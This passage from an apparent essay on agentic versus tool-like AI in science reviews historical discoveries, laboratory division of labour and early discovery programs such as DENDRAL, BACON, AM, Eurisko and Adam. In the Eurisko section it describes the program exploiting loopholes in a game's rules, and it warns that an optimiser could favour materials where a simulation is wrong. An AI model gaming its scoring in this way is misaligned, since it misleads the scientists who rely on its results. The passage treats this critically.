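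Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, had to persist before she had a striking result. She wanted to use messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery, as a medicine. Funders turned down her applications, and in 1995 the university demoted her. She and the immunologist Drew Weissman later found that messenger RNA made in the laboratory causes inflammation, while some natural kinds of RNA do not. Natural RNA often carries small chemical changes, and in 2005 they reported that adding such changes to their laboratory-made RNA largely prevented the inflammation. The main messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 use a closely related change.

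If researchers had asked an oracle AI why one RNA caused inflammation and another did not, it could well have ranked the chemical changes among the likeliest explanations, because biologists already knew that immune cells tell bacterial DNA from human DNA partly by a similar difference. Karikó would still have needed someone to pay her salary. Other groups were also working on messenger RNA, so the vaccines might still have been developed without her, but later.

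Marshall and Karikó needed persistence mainly to get money, laboratory space and a hearing from other people. They might have needed less of it if they had had an oracle that their colleagues trusted and that gave the unpopular idea a fair probability. An oracle that repeated what specialists believed would have made their task harder. In either case, a person could persist and put the questions to the oracle. These cases therefore support the claim that research needs someone who pursues a goal, but they give little support to the claim that the AI must do so.

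A better argument for agents is that they could speed up discovery, as the decade-long delay in developing penicillin suggests. Fleming's paper was in print all that time, but almost nobody followed it up. An AI that searched the literature unprompted and ordered tests of findings that looked neglected might have shown penicillin's value years earlier. A program with standing instructions to list neglected findings would have done part of the same job, but someone would still have had to read the list and pay for the tests.

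### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was departing from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it must be. French observers showed little interest in searching for it. He wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin, who found Neptune on the night the letter arrived, 23 September 1846, within one degree of the predicted place.

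Le Verrier's calculation of Neptune's position was the hard part, and the search took less than an hour. Even recognising the planet was routine work. James Challis, who was searching in Cambridge on the basis of a rival calculation by John Couch Adams, had recorded Neptune twice that August without realising it, because he had not properly compared his observations from different nights. Bengio and his colleagues want roughly this division of labour for Scientist AI, with a machine doing Le Verrier's part and people choosing the problem and making the observations.

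Le Verrier then found that Mercury's orbit drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory allows. In 1859 he reasoned as he had before and proposed one or more unseen bodies close to the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a planet cross the Sun's face, and Le Verrier believed him. Astronomers searched for the planet, which was named Vulcan, on and off for decades. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with general relativity.

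A predictor that had learned from the discovery of Neptune would probably have predicted Vulcan, which was reasonable given the evidence in 1859. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally treat an anomaly as a puzzle to solve within the theory they share. They eventually solve most anomalies, and a scientist who examined every one would get little done. A few persist until scientists lose confidence in the theory, and even then they abandon it only when they have a replacement. The anomalies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury looked like the same sort of puzzle, and the size of Mercury's drift didn't show that it was different.

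Astronomers hunted persistently for Vulcan, but more persistence would not have helped because they lacked another theory of gravity. The research cycle in Scientist AI fails in the same way when the right theory is not among the candidates.

Kuhn also thought that anomalies show up only against precise expectations. Predictors are rather well suited to detecting them, because they can flag any result that differs from their numerical predictions.

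### Surprises in working laboratories

Famous cases make anomalies look rare. In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He picked projects that were just starting, so neither he nor the scientists knew which would succeed. He recorded the weekly meetings where people presented their results, and interviewed the presenters before and after.

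Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker then counted the surprises in four meetings of one laboratory. The six experiments discussed had 70 conditions, of which 22 gave expected results, 18 gave unexpected results, and 30 were exploratory tests for which nobody had made a prediction. Surprises were therefore 26% of all the results, or 45% of those for which someone had made a prediction. The share may be lower elsewhere, because they chose this laboratory for its good supply of both expected and unexpected results. Times Higher Education reports that more than half of the experiments in Dunbar's recordings produced unexpected results. Counting by experiment would tend to raise the figure, since an experiment with a dozen conditions counts as unexpected if only one of them gives a surprise.

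The scientists gave most of their attention to the surprises. Unexpected results prompted about ten exchanges each in the group, and expected ones about one each (176 and 23 in total). Twelve of the 18 surprises led to new hypotheses. The Wilson Quarterly's *Better Science Through Failure*, summarising a magazine article on Dunbar's work, claims that researchers almost always blamed mistakes for their surprises, but Dunbar's own chapter reports little attempt to explain them away. The scientists did ignore surprises that came early in a project and contradicted only an assumption about how to get the experiment to work, but they took notice of those that came late or contradicted something central to the field.

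Noticing a surprising result and at first taking it seriously therefore seem to be ordinary laboratory habits. In the 1980s, before Dunbar's study, Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon built such a habit into KEKADA, a program that models how Hans Krebs discovered the urea cycle. Colleagues also matter because they revise or reject a researcher's conclusions, and an oracle could do some of that. In another laboratory in Dunbar's study, the group narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of the eleven conclusions that one researcher drew from his data.

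Yaqub's study shows that luck and purpose can combine in different ways. Starting from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, he gathered 118 examples of serendipity, or unexpected and useful discovery. He dropped eight and sorted the rest by whether the researchers had a target and what the discovery solved.

| Yaqub's type | Was there a target? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
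| Mertonian | Yes | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat, then let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Investigators of a mustard gas explosion found soldiers' white blood cells falling, which led to chemotherapy |
| Bushian | No | A problem people already had | A patient on a new drug for hives stopped getting travel-sick |
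| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | A chemist dropped a flask that cracked but held together, then heard about injuries from car windows |

Only Goodyear succeeded by sticking to his goal. The mustard gas investigators had to turn their attention away from theirs, and an agent that held tightly to its goal might do this worse than a distractible person. In the flask case, someone had to remember a solution until its problem turned up. That requires a good memory, and an oracle would be very well suited to it.

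Yaqub finds four causes of such discoveries: a theory that makes the odd result stand out, an observer with the right habits or instruments, errors, and contact between people who know different things. He worries that pursuing efficiency could suppress the errors. Marshall's bacteria would not have grown if the laboratory had always discarded its plates on time, whether a person, a script or an agent ran the laboratory.

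### What the histories leave out

Suppose a thousand scientists each spend a decade on an idea that their colleagues reject, and ten turn out to be right. Historians write about the ten, all of whom persisted, so persistence looks essential even though only one in a hundred persistent scientists was right. Nobody knows the real proportion. Pauling was at least as stubborn about quasicrystals as Shechtman was, and he was wrong. Dunbar's study avoids part of this problem because he chose the projects early and some of them failed, but one year is too short to capture a case like Karikó's.

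The stories may also be unreliable. Merton often tried and failed to confirm the ones he collected, and Yaqub required only that stories be plausible. Scientific papers usually omit dead ends, and some discoverers play down luck for fear of looking less competent. Memory is also incomplete. Dunbar found that scientists interviewed after a meeting could rarely recall the analogies they had used in it. A discoverer may well remember years of determination better than a colleague's passing remark.

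Whether a discoverer seems to have had a target also depends on where the story starts. Yaqub notes that Goodyear seems to have had none if we look only at the moment when his rubber touched the stove.

The example of the imaginary oracle relies on hindsight, because we already know which question to ask. A doctor in 1930 who asked for a list of harmless substances that kill bacteria might have received hundreds of names, with penicillin far from the top, and testing each one would have taken time and money. Someone could train a model only on text from before 1930 and see where it ranks penicillin on such a list. This would test the oracle's predictions, but not whether a doctor who read the list would have gone on to make enough of the drug to treat anyone.

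## How laboratories divide direction from technical work

Many scientists who direct research do little of the technical work themselves. A principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory or holds its grant, chooses the problems, raises the money and decides what the results mean. Students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians grow the cells, run the instruments and process the data. Supporters of tool AI can point to this arrangement as a model, since a person who can set the aim for twenty others could perhaps also set it for machines that have no aims of their own.

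Vannevar Bush, who organised American research during the Second World War, held an early version of the idea that machines could do the technical work of science while people direct it. According to Michael Scroggins and Irene Pasquetto, who study the labour behind data-intensive science, Bush saw technicians as passive functionaries whom machines would soon replace. In his 1945 essay *As We May Think*, he left creative thought to people and gave repetitive thought to machines. Replacing technicians this way depends on their work being mostly repetitive.

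### Boyle's assistants

Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist known for his law relating the pressure and volume of a gas, ran his laboratory in a similar way. In *The Invisible Technician*, the historian Steven Shapin (1989) describes the paid assistants who tended Boyle's furnaces, worked his air pump and wrote down the readings. Boyle seldom named them, and they tended to appear in his reports when something broke or leaked.

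Some of Boyle's assistants did much more than follow orders. Boyle admitted in print that Denis Papin, who worked for him in the 1670s, had carried out and written up a series of experiments with an air pump of Papin's own design, and that some of the conclusions were Papin's too. Shapin attributes the assistants' invisibility to social status. Boyle was a gentleman whose word other gentlemen trusted, while his assistants were servants, so readers credited Boyle with the knowledge regardless of who had done the thinking.

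Published reports are a poor guide to who makes the decisions in a laboratory. Timaite and Castelle suggest studying when people start to treat something as an agent. Boyle's readers did not treat his assistants as agents, but an assistant still had to decide what to do when the air pump leaked.

John Lienhard, of the University of Houston, draws a stronger lesson from Shapin's article. In his opinion, a scientist can delegate only routine work, and the system of servitude "fails utterly when we need new ideas". Papin looks like a counterexample, since he contributed ideas as an assistant. His case better supports the weaker point that a director who wants only obedience may never hear her staff's ideas.

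### What technicians decide for themselves

For *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994), Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky watched technicians at work in biology laboratories. Scientists mostly work with numbers, images and charts, which technicians produce using cells and machines that often don't work as expected. Much of a technician's job is therefore handling problems, which Barley and Bechky divide into mistakes, malfunctions and enigmas (problems whose cause is unclear). Written procedures cover only some of these problems. For the rest, technicians rely on long experience with particular materials and instruments, experience that the scientists they work for may lack.

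Suppose a technician on the electrolyte project tests a pellet and measures almost no current. The pellet may have cracked, a contact may be loose, the powder may have absorbed water from the air, or the material may be a poor conductor. She will probably clean the contacts and press another pellet before she tells anyone, so the principal investigator hears only about the later reading. Her choices therefore affect what the laboratory concludes. The team can abandon a good material because she gave up too early, or keep a bad one because she repeated the test until the number looked right.

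In *Technicians Strike Back*, a letter to the magazine The Scientist, Kate Borland wrote that in 30 years as a research technician she had seen bad science she couldn't fix, but had saved other people a great deal of embarrassment. This is one person's account of her own work, but it fits what Barley and Bechky saw.

A technician who tracks down a fault has a goal (a sound measurement), can act on the equipment, and changes her approach if the first repair fails. She has agency for the length of the task, like the small agent that could make compounds in Drexler's scheme. A predictor could identify the most likely fault, but someone or something would still have to press the next pellet.

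### Who leads in teams of authors

Many journals now require authors to say who did what, and researchers have used these statements to measure the division of labour. Haeussler and Sauermann (2020), summarised by Phys.org in *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams*, analysed 12,964 articles from a range of fields. The share of specialists, who do only one or a few kinds of work, rises with team size and levels off at about 30% in teams of 15. The share of generalists, who do many kinds, falls to about 18% in teams of ten or more. A team of 15 would therefore have four or five specialists, about three generalists, and seven or eight people in between.

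Authors in small teams share conceptual work, such as designing the study, more widely than empirical work, while in large teams the reverse is true. The principal-investigator model therefore describes large teams better than small ones, although large teams also have some members who do a bit of everything.

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, asked whether the division affects the research. They took 89,575 contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* and grouped the 25 most common activities by how often the same author did them. This produced a leading group (conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing) and a supporting group (collecting, preparing, performing, analysing, and lighter contributions such as commenting and editing).

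Their measure of hierarchy is the lead ratio, the share of a team's authors who had leading roles. A team of ten with one leader scores 0.1. The average was between 0.38 and 0.45 in the four journals, so about four authors in ten helped direct the work.

Xu and colleagues then trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers without such statements. Papers from flatter teams were more likely to be among the 10% that combined ideas in the most unusual ways, and less likely to develop existing work in small steps. They also received fewer citations in the first ten years and more after twenty. The pattern held when the same person moved between teams, and after adjusting for team size and the authors' career ages. The main text plots these effects but gives no single figure for their size.

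These results don't show that flatness causes originality, and Xu and colleagues say that the causality is unclear. Following the same person controls for lasting differences between people, but not for differences between projects. Sequencing hundreds of genomes takes many people and few new ideas, so the project may determine both the shape of the team and the novelty of the paper. The estimated ratios are also rough. They correlate at 0.66 with the real ones, so they account for about 44% of the variation (0.66²). They also leave out technicians who are thanked in a footnote rather than listed as authors.

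The trend is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues estimate that teams in which fewer than half the authors lead grew from 50% of all teams in 1950 to 70% in 2015. *Not Just Large* (2026), which uses 150,817 papers with contribution statements, finds that teams are becoming flatter in every country it covers. The two findings may not conflict, because Xu and colleagues' contribution statements begin in 2003 and their figures for earlier years come from the model.

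The implications for a laboratory that replaces its supporting staff with tools are unclear. If software replaces the six supporting members of a team of eight, only the two leaders remain, and the ratio of leaders to team members rises from 0.25 to 1. This should help if flat teams do well because nobody is stuck in a supporting role. If they do well because more people think about the project's direction, it changes nothing, since there are still only two people doing so. It could do harm if the six used to contribute ideas that the statements left out.

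*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021), which measures hierarchy by how long each team member has been publishing, links flat teams with greater impact. It also cites management research in which hierarchy helped when tasks were stable, simple and predictable, and flatness helped when they were changing and ambiguous. This suggests that central direction is safest for tasks like screening 32 million candidate crystals through fixed filters. Working out why the best crystal conducts so badly is closer to the ambiguous kind of task, where flat teams did better.

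### The signal nobody asked for

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, now Jocelyn Bell Burnell, was a doctoral student at Cambridge under the radio astronomer Antony Hewish. Hewish wanted to find quasars, which are very bright and distant objects, by looking for the twinkling of their radio waves as they pass through gas streaming from the Sun. He designed a telescope for this, and Bell spent two years helping to build it. When it began operating that July, her job was to run it and read the charts. It produced about 100 feet of chart paper a day, and one sweep of the sky took four days.

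Bell Burnell recalled in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, a speech she gave ten years later, that she noticed about a quarter of an inch of "scruff" that looked like neither a quasar nor interference from human equipment. She then remembered seeing it before, from the same patch of sky. Hewish said in his Nobel lecture that the signal came from the direction opposite the Sun, where strong twinkling is rare. He first suspected interference, and later a flaring star.

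Bell and Hewish decided to record the source on faster-moving paper, which would spread the signal out. Bell went to the observatory every day for weeks and recorded nothing, because the source had faded. She skipped one day to go to a lecture, and the ordinary chart showed that the source had come back while she was away. On 28 November she caught a string of pulses about one and a third seconds apart. Hewish thought they must be artificial. Shortly before Christmas, Bell saw a similar trace on a chart of another part of the sky, went out in the middle of the night and recorded a second set of pulses. Two such sources in different places made a human or alien transmitter very unlikely, and they turned out to be pulsars, the spinning remains of collapsed stars.

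Bell's assigned task was to find quasars, and pulsars went into an appendix of her thesis. A student who did only the assigned work could have written the thesis without making the discovery. The main difficulty for the principal-investigator model is that some of the most valuable results answer questions the director didn't ask. She learns of them only if someone working under her notices them and investigates.

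### Whether a flag would be enough

Noticing the scruff did not require a goal. Bell Burnell recalled that the group chose at first not to analyse the charts by computer, partly because a person can recognise unfamiliar kinds of signal and programming a computer to do so was difficult. This is easier now, because a predictor that has learned what quasars and interference look like can mark whatever fits neither.

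The difficulty is the number of false alarms. A 400-foot chart contains 19,200 quarter-inch strips, so a tool that wrongly marked 1% of them would produce 192 false alarms in every sweep. But the tool could also check, as Bell did, whether the oddity came back at the same point in the sky. Stars cross the sky about four minutes earlier each day, while interference from human equipment tends to recur at the same time of day. If false alarms were random, the chance of one at the same point in the sky in three given sweeps would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which leaves about 0.02 false alarms on the whole chart. A real tool would do worse, because interference is not random and the pulsar's signal came and went. Even so, a program that wasn't designed to look for pulsars could plausibly have put the scruff at the top of a short list.

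Somebody would then have had to act on the list. Hewish took the scruff seriously enough to want a faster recording, so a flag might well have been enough in this case, provided someone was also willing to go to the observatory day after day. In a laboratory that had replaced its students with tools, Hewish would have had to make those trips himself.

A tool can flag only what the instrument records. Many radio telescopes of the time averaged their signals over several seconds, which smoothed away pulses this fast, so no program could have found them in the data. Hewish's telescope could register them because it was built to study twinkling, which is also rapid.

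Many flags also can't be resolved from the data alone, because someone has to do something to the equipment to find out whether an odd reading is a fault or a discovery. Technicians now handle most such cases on their own. If a tool raised 50 flags a week and each took two hours to check, that would be 100 hours of work, more than two full-time jobs. A system allowed to run a short list of quick, harmless checks, such as repeating the measurement or swapping a contact, could clear many of the flags and report the rest. It would be a limited agent, whose goal was only to complete the list, and the principal investigator would still decide which of the remaining odd readings were worth a month of someone's time.

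### Delegating to people and delegating to tools

A principal investigator can give short instructions because her staff know what she is trying to achieve. She might tell them to "make the series and see how well it conducts" without explaining what to do if a pellet cracks, or that she would want to know if one sample glowed in the dark. A system without goals could fill many of these gaps by predicting what she would say if asked. Acting on the prediction, and trying something else when that fails, requires agency.

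The division of labour in laboratories therefore shows that one person can direct work that others carry out, partly because the others make many small decisions and occasionally an important one. It doesn't show that people or machines without goals could do the work, since the staff in all these laboratories had goals. Like the histories of discovery, this supports the claim about research much more than the claim about AI, because a technician or student can stay at the bench and use predictors herself. Scientist AI would leave her there, but the principal-investigator model would give her job to a machine, and that job is harder to do without agency than an adviser's.

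Principal investigators also learned to judge results by spending years on someone else's staff. Xu and colleagues found that supporting authors publish more when they work in flatter teams, and think such teams are important for training scientists. A laboratory that gave all its supporting work to tools would need another way to train its future directors.

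## Early discovery programs from DENDRAL to the robot scientist Adam

Since the 1960s, computer scientists have written programs that automate parts of scientific research. Some worked only on problems a scientist gave them. Others chose what to investigate next, so they provide early evidence about whether a machine discovers more when it directs itself.

### DENDRAL

In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was looking for a scientific problem he could use to study how a machine could form hypotheses. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out the structure of molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the charged ones by mass, and the chemist has to infer the original molecule from them. Lederberg wanted to identify compounds on Mars, including any missing from the libraries of spectra on Earth.

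In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe the program they built for this. It represents a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and works in three stages.

1. **Plan.** Rules taken from expert chemists turn features of the spectrum into constraints, such as a group of atoms that the molecule must contain.
2. **Generate.** An algorithm based on Lederberg's work lists every structure that fits the chemical formula and the constraints, each exactly once.
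3. **Test.** Another part of the program predicts how each candidate would break up, and ranks the candidates by how well the prediction matches the measured spectrum.

In one demonstration of the generator, the user enters the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and nine further constraints, such as the absence of methyl groups, and the program lists 47 possible structures. A chemist could look through the drawings or go back to the laboratory for data that would rule some of them out.

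If DENDRAL's constraints are correct, its list of structures must include the right one. Scientist AI has no such guarantee, because nobody can list every possible theory. Lindsay and colleagues point out that most problems lack a complete generator like DENDRAL's, and that inventing one may take considerable intellectual effort. For DENDRAL, people did that work before the program ran.

A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned the chemical rules themselves. It received spectra of compounds with known structures, generated possible rules about which bonds break, and kept those that fitted the data. Buchanan and Feigenbaum reported in 1978 that it had recovered known rules and found new ones for three related families of steroids. Lindsay and colleagues call the change from finding structures to finding rules a surprisingly small step, because both programs plan, generate and test.

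DENDRAL's developers acknowledge that chemists used it little. The program helped most when it listed between about a dozen and a hundred candidate structures. If it listed only a few, the chemist could probably have solved the problem alone, and if it listed a thousand, the problem was hardly closer to a solution. When the team ran it on about a dozen published papers, it often found other structures that fitted the stated constraints, but the chemist had already found the right one in all but one case. Only a few laboratories used the whole system, although companies adopted parts of it, such as the method for finding a given fragment within a molecule.

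For the Mars project, the DENDRAL team would have liked a machine that could analyse spectra on the planet without people nearby, because radio signals take a long time to travel to Mars and back. But NASA had settled the design of its Viking mission by 1970, before any computer fit for space could run DENDRAL.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others, searched for laws in tables of numbers. Its main rules were simple:

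- If a quantity is the same in every row, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.

Suppose three planets orbit the Sun at distances (D) of 1, 4 and 9, with periods (P) of 1, 8 and 27, in convenient units.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
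| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

The planets' distances (D) and periods (P) rise together, so BACON calculates D/P, which falls. Because D rises as D/P falls, it multiplies them to get D²/P, which rises. It then multiplies D/P by D²/P to get D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. This is Kepler's third law: the cube of a planet's distance is proportional to the square of its period.

Johannes Kepler published the law in 1619, more than twenty years after he began looking for a connection between the planets' distances and their periods. He needed Tycho Brahe's observations, and he needed Copernicus's theory to know that he should use distances from the Sun. BACON started with two columns of data that people already knew were related. If the table had also listed 18 irrelevant properties, such as each planet's colour coded as a number, the program would have had 190 pairs of columns to consider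 instead of one.

The data were also free of measurement error. If an astronomer had recorded planet B's period as 8.4, its value of D³/P² would be about 0.91. Someone has to decide how much the values can vary and still count as "the same", and with a loose tolerance the program accepts false laws. Lindsay and colleagues contrast this approach with DENDRAL, which allows for error in any measurement and weighs many pieces of evidence instead of relying on one strict test.

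*A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that BACON's rediscoveries mattered because they suggested that discovery follows a method. It adds that working scientists did not recognise their own practice in them. I think the scientists had a point, since people had already chosen and measured the variables, and BACON needed only a few steps to do the rest.

### AM and its agenda

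AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976, had no particular problem to solve. It started with 115 basic mathematical concepts, many of them about sets, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for developing them. Each concept had blanks to fill in, such as examples and generalisations. AM kept an agenda of blanks to fill in, ranked by the strength of the reasons for filling them. It repeatedly carried out the task at the top, which often added new concepts and tasks.

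For example, AM looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to generalise any concept with so few examples, so it loosened "is equal to" into "has the same length as". This was a step towards numbers, because a number is what all collections of the same size have in common. AM later reached multiplication, divisors and prime numbers.

AM followed fixed rules to rediscover mathematics that Lenat already knew. Lenat had written its rules about what was interesting, so his aims had gone into the program. AM's steady discoveries are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed for a while against the claim that research needs someone who pursues a goal. Lenat considered whether the heuristics were just known mathematics in disguise, but he strongly doubted it. AM also stopped producing much of interest once it had moved some way from its starting concepts.

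### The dispute over why AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as an example of a wider problem in AI, that researchers built impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they embodied. They complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its performance. This matters for the question of agency because readers can't tell how much AM discovered unless they know which steps came from general rules and which Lenat had more or less built in.

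Lenat gave his own explanation in two papers of the period. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by changing the code. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change often produced another meaningful concept. For instance, a Lisp program that checks whether two lists are equal compares their first items, then applies the same check to the rest. If the comparison of first items is deleted, the program checks only whether the lists have the same length.

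In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argue that AM eventually failed because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. When it reached number theory, its rules were mostly ones written for more basic concepts. On their account, AM succeeded partly because of a lucky choice of language, which is a large concession to the critics.

Other researchers were also disappointed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. Haase rebuilt Lenat's next program as Cyrano, which also got from sets to numbers. This is some evidence that AM's best-known result did not depend on hidden help, though it may only show that numbers are easy to reach from sets. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a failure in method,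 because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleet

If AM failed because it lacked new heuristics, the obvious remedy was a program that could invent them, and *EURISKO* describes Lenat's attempt to build one. Eurisko stores each heuristic as a concept that other heuristics can examine, test and change. At first, each heuristic was one large piece of Lisp code, and small changes usually made it useless. Lenat therefore divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and actions, so that changing one part usually produced a different but sensible rule.

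Eurisko's results in mathematics were modest. It started with about 200 concepts, considered another thousand in 500 hours, and judged 200 of the new ones interesting, which people later confirmed. Eleven were useful new heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to calculate an inverse function even if the program would need the function only once. But Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought this might be because so many great minds had already searched there. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, but its changes always introduced bugs.

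Eurisko did much better at Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship has about 50 settings with roughly ten values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible ship designs. Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts describing the game. It then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

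Most players entered about 20 large, fast ships with huge guns. The game's designers had also used a linear programming model, which gave about 20 giant ships as the best fleet. Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and destroyed about five of the enemy's 20. At that rate, the enemy would run out of ships first. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mainly fast, unarmoured ships.

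Lenat gave himself roughly 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Eurisko produced all the unusual designs and recognised the importance of most of them. After every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The work took 1,300 hours, so he stepped in about a hundred times.

Eurisko's winning design is the best evidence from the early programs that a machine's freedom to explore can matter. People directing an ordinary optimisation tool had missed the design, and experienced players jeered at it. But Lenat was also directing Eurisko, so both results came from people working with programs. The comparison doesn't show what Eurisko would have done alone, or what a patient player could have done with only the battle simulator.

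Many of Eurisko's discoveries were also loopholes in the game's rules. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat accepted that little of this would apply to a real navy. Loopholes are useful for winning a game, but relying on one in science is a mistake. For example, a program free to optimise against the electrolyte team's simulation might well choose the materials for which the simulation was most wrong.

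### KEKADA and following up surprises

In *The Processes of Scientific Discovery* (1988), Kulkarni and Simon explained how KEKADA, their model of Krebs's work on urea, chose experiments by looking for surprises. Before each experiment, the program set an expected range for the result. If the result fell outside the range, explaining it became the program's next problem. It had general strategies for this, such as testing similar substances, changing the conditions to make the effect larger, and dividing a process into steps.

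Krebs had been adding different substances to slices of liver and measuring how much urea the slices made from ammonia. One amino acid, ornithine, increased urea production far more than he expected. When KEKADA reached the same result, it tested related substances and smaller quantities. A little ornithine produced more urea than its own nitrogen could account for, so the liver had to be reusing it, which is the central idea of the urea cycle.

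Kulkarni and Simon wrote KEKADA's strategies after studying a historian's reconstruction of Krebs's notebooks, so it is unsurprising that the strategies followed his path. KEKADA also had no laboratory and relied on people for its results. Still, it shows that a program can pursue an anomaly by following a rule, without anything like curiosity. The rule depends on a well-chosen expected range. If the range is too wide, the program will miss discoveries, and if it is too narrow, the program will change direction with every noisy reading.

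### Adam

Adam, built by Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales, had a laboratory. King, Rowland and colleagues reported its work in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam's job was to find the genes that encode certain yeast enzymes. Biologists knew these enzymes must exist because yeast carried out the reactions they catalyze, but did not know which genes encoded them.

Adam began with a logical model of yeast's metabolism. For each enzyme in the model with no known gene, it looked up genes that make that enzyme in other organisms and searched for similar sequences in yeast. Each match gave a hypothesis that the yeast gene makes the enzyme. Adam then designed an experiment in which yeast without the gene, when given particular nutrients, should grow differently from normal yeast if the hypothesis was right. A robot took the right strains from a freezer, grew them and measured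 how cloudy the liquid became, and the software compared the growth curves. People only had to supply materials and remove waste.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed a test at the 5% significance level. If all 20 had been false, we would expect about one to pass by chance. The work produced 6.6 million growth measurements, and the team checked conclusions by hand. For one enzyme, Adam found three genes. People may have missed them because removing one of three genes that do the same job changes growth only slightly, and detecting the change takes many careful measurements.

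King's group had tested an earlier version of the system in a 2004 study of how to choose experiments. One strategy weighed the information expected from each experiment against its cost, the trade-off Peirce described in his economics of research. It did about as well as people, and it cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

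Adam was an agent in a narrow field, since it had a goal, could act on the world through its robots, and continued from one experiment to the next. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* treats it as unsettled whether such a system discovers things or only carries out a well-specified protocol. A more definite question is whether a person could have steered Adam. Adam could start over a thousand experiments a day, so a biologist approving them one by one would have had less than 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. But she could have approved the 20 hypotheses instead. Experiments lasted up to five days, and an hour of thought beforehand would have added less than 1% to a round of that length. Adam's robots clearly saved labour, but letting it choose what to test probably saved much less.

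### What people had already decided

People chose the problem, the representation and the measure of success for every one of these programs, including those that set their own tasks.

| Program | Problem | Representation | Measure of success | What the program chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | Find a compound's structure | Graphs of atoms and bonds | Match with the measured spectrum | Which structures to keep |
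| Meta-DENDRAL | Learn how a family of compounds breaks up | Rules linking parts of a molecule to breaks | Fit to the spectra of known compounds | Which rules to keep |
| BACON | Find a law connecting given variables | A table of numbers | A quantity that stays constant | Which ratios and products to try |
| AM | Explore elementary mathematics | Short Lisp programs | Lenat's rules about what is interesting | Which concepts to study and define |
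| Eurisko, in Traveller | Design a winning fleet | Ships, weapons and heuristics as lists of properties | Simulated battles and Lenat's reviews | Designs and new design rules |
| KEKADA | Explain how the liver makes urea | Substances, reactions and expected yields | An explanation of each surprise | The next experiment |
| Adam | Match yeast genes to enzymes | A logical model of metabolism | Differences in growth | Hypotheses and experiments |

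AM and Eurisko had the most freedom to choose their next question, and both stalled in mathematics. DENDRAL had almost no such freedom, and it was probably the most useful to working scientists, though its use was limited. Lindsay and colleagues concluded that helping people solve problems is a more realistic goal than doing their jobs for them. They thought automating a whole task could cost more than it was worth and would delay any benefit.

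That history gives some support to people who favour directed tools, but it includes only seven programs, which differed in many ways besides how much freedom they had. DENDRAL had a team of chemists and computer scientists for over a decade, while AM was one student's doctoral project. Adam chose its own hypotheses and experiments and did not stall, though its task was narrow.

Lenat's explanation for AM's decline is also technical. AM's changes to Lisp code stopped producing meaningful ideas, and a mathematician directing the program by hand would have had the same poor ideas to choose from. Language models have reduced this problem because they can vary an idea written in ordinary words or code and often get something sensible, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Someone must still decide which results are worth having, as Lenat did for AM when he wrote its rules and for Eurisko in his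 regular reviews.

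## Predictors and search tools directed by scientists

AI's best-known successes in science look more like DENDRAL than AM. In each case, people gave the system a problem and a way to score the answers, and it produced answers they could not have found as quickly.

### AlphaFold

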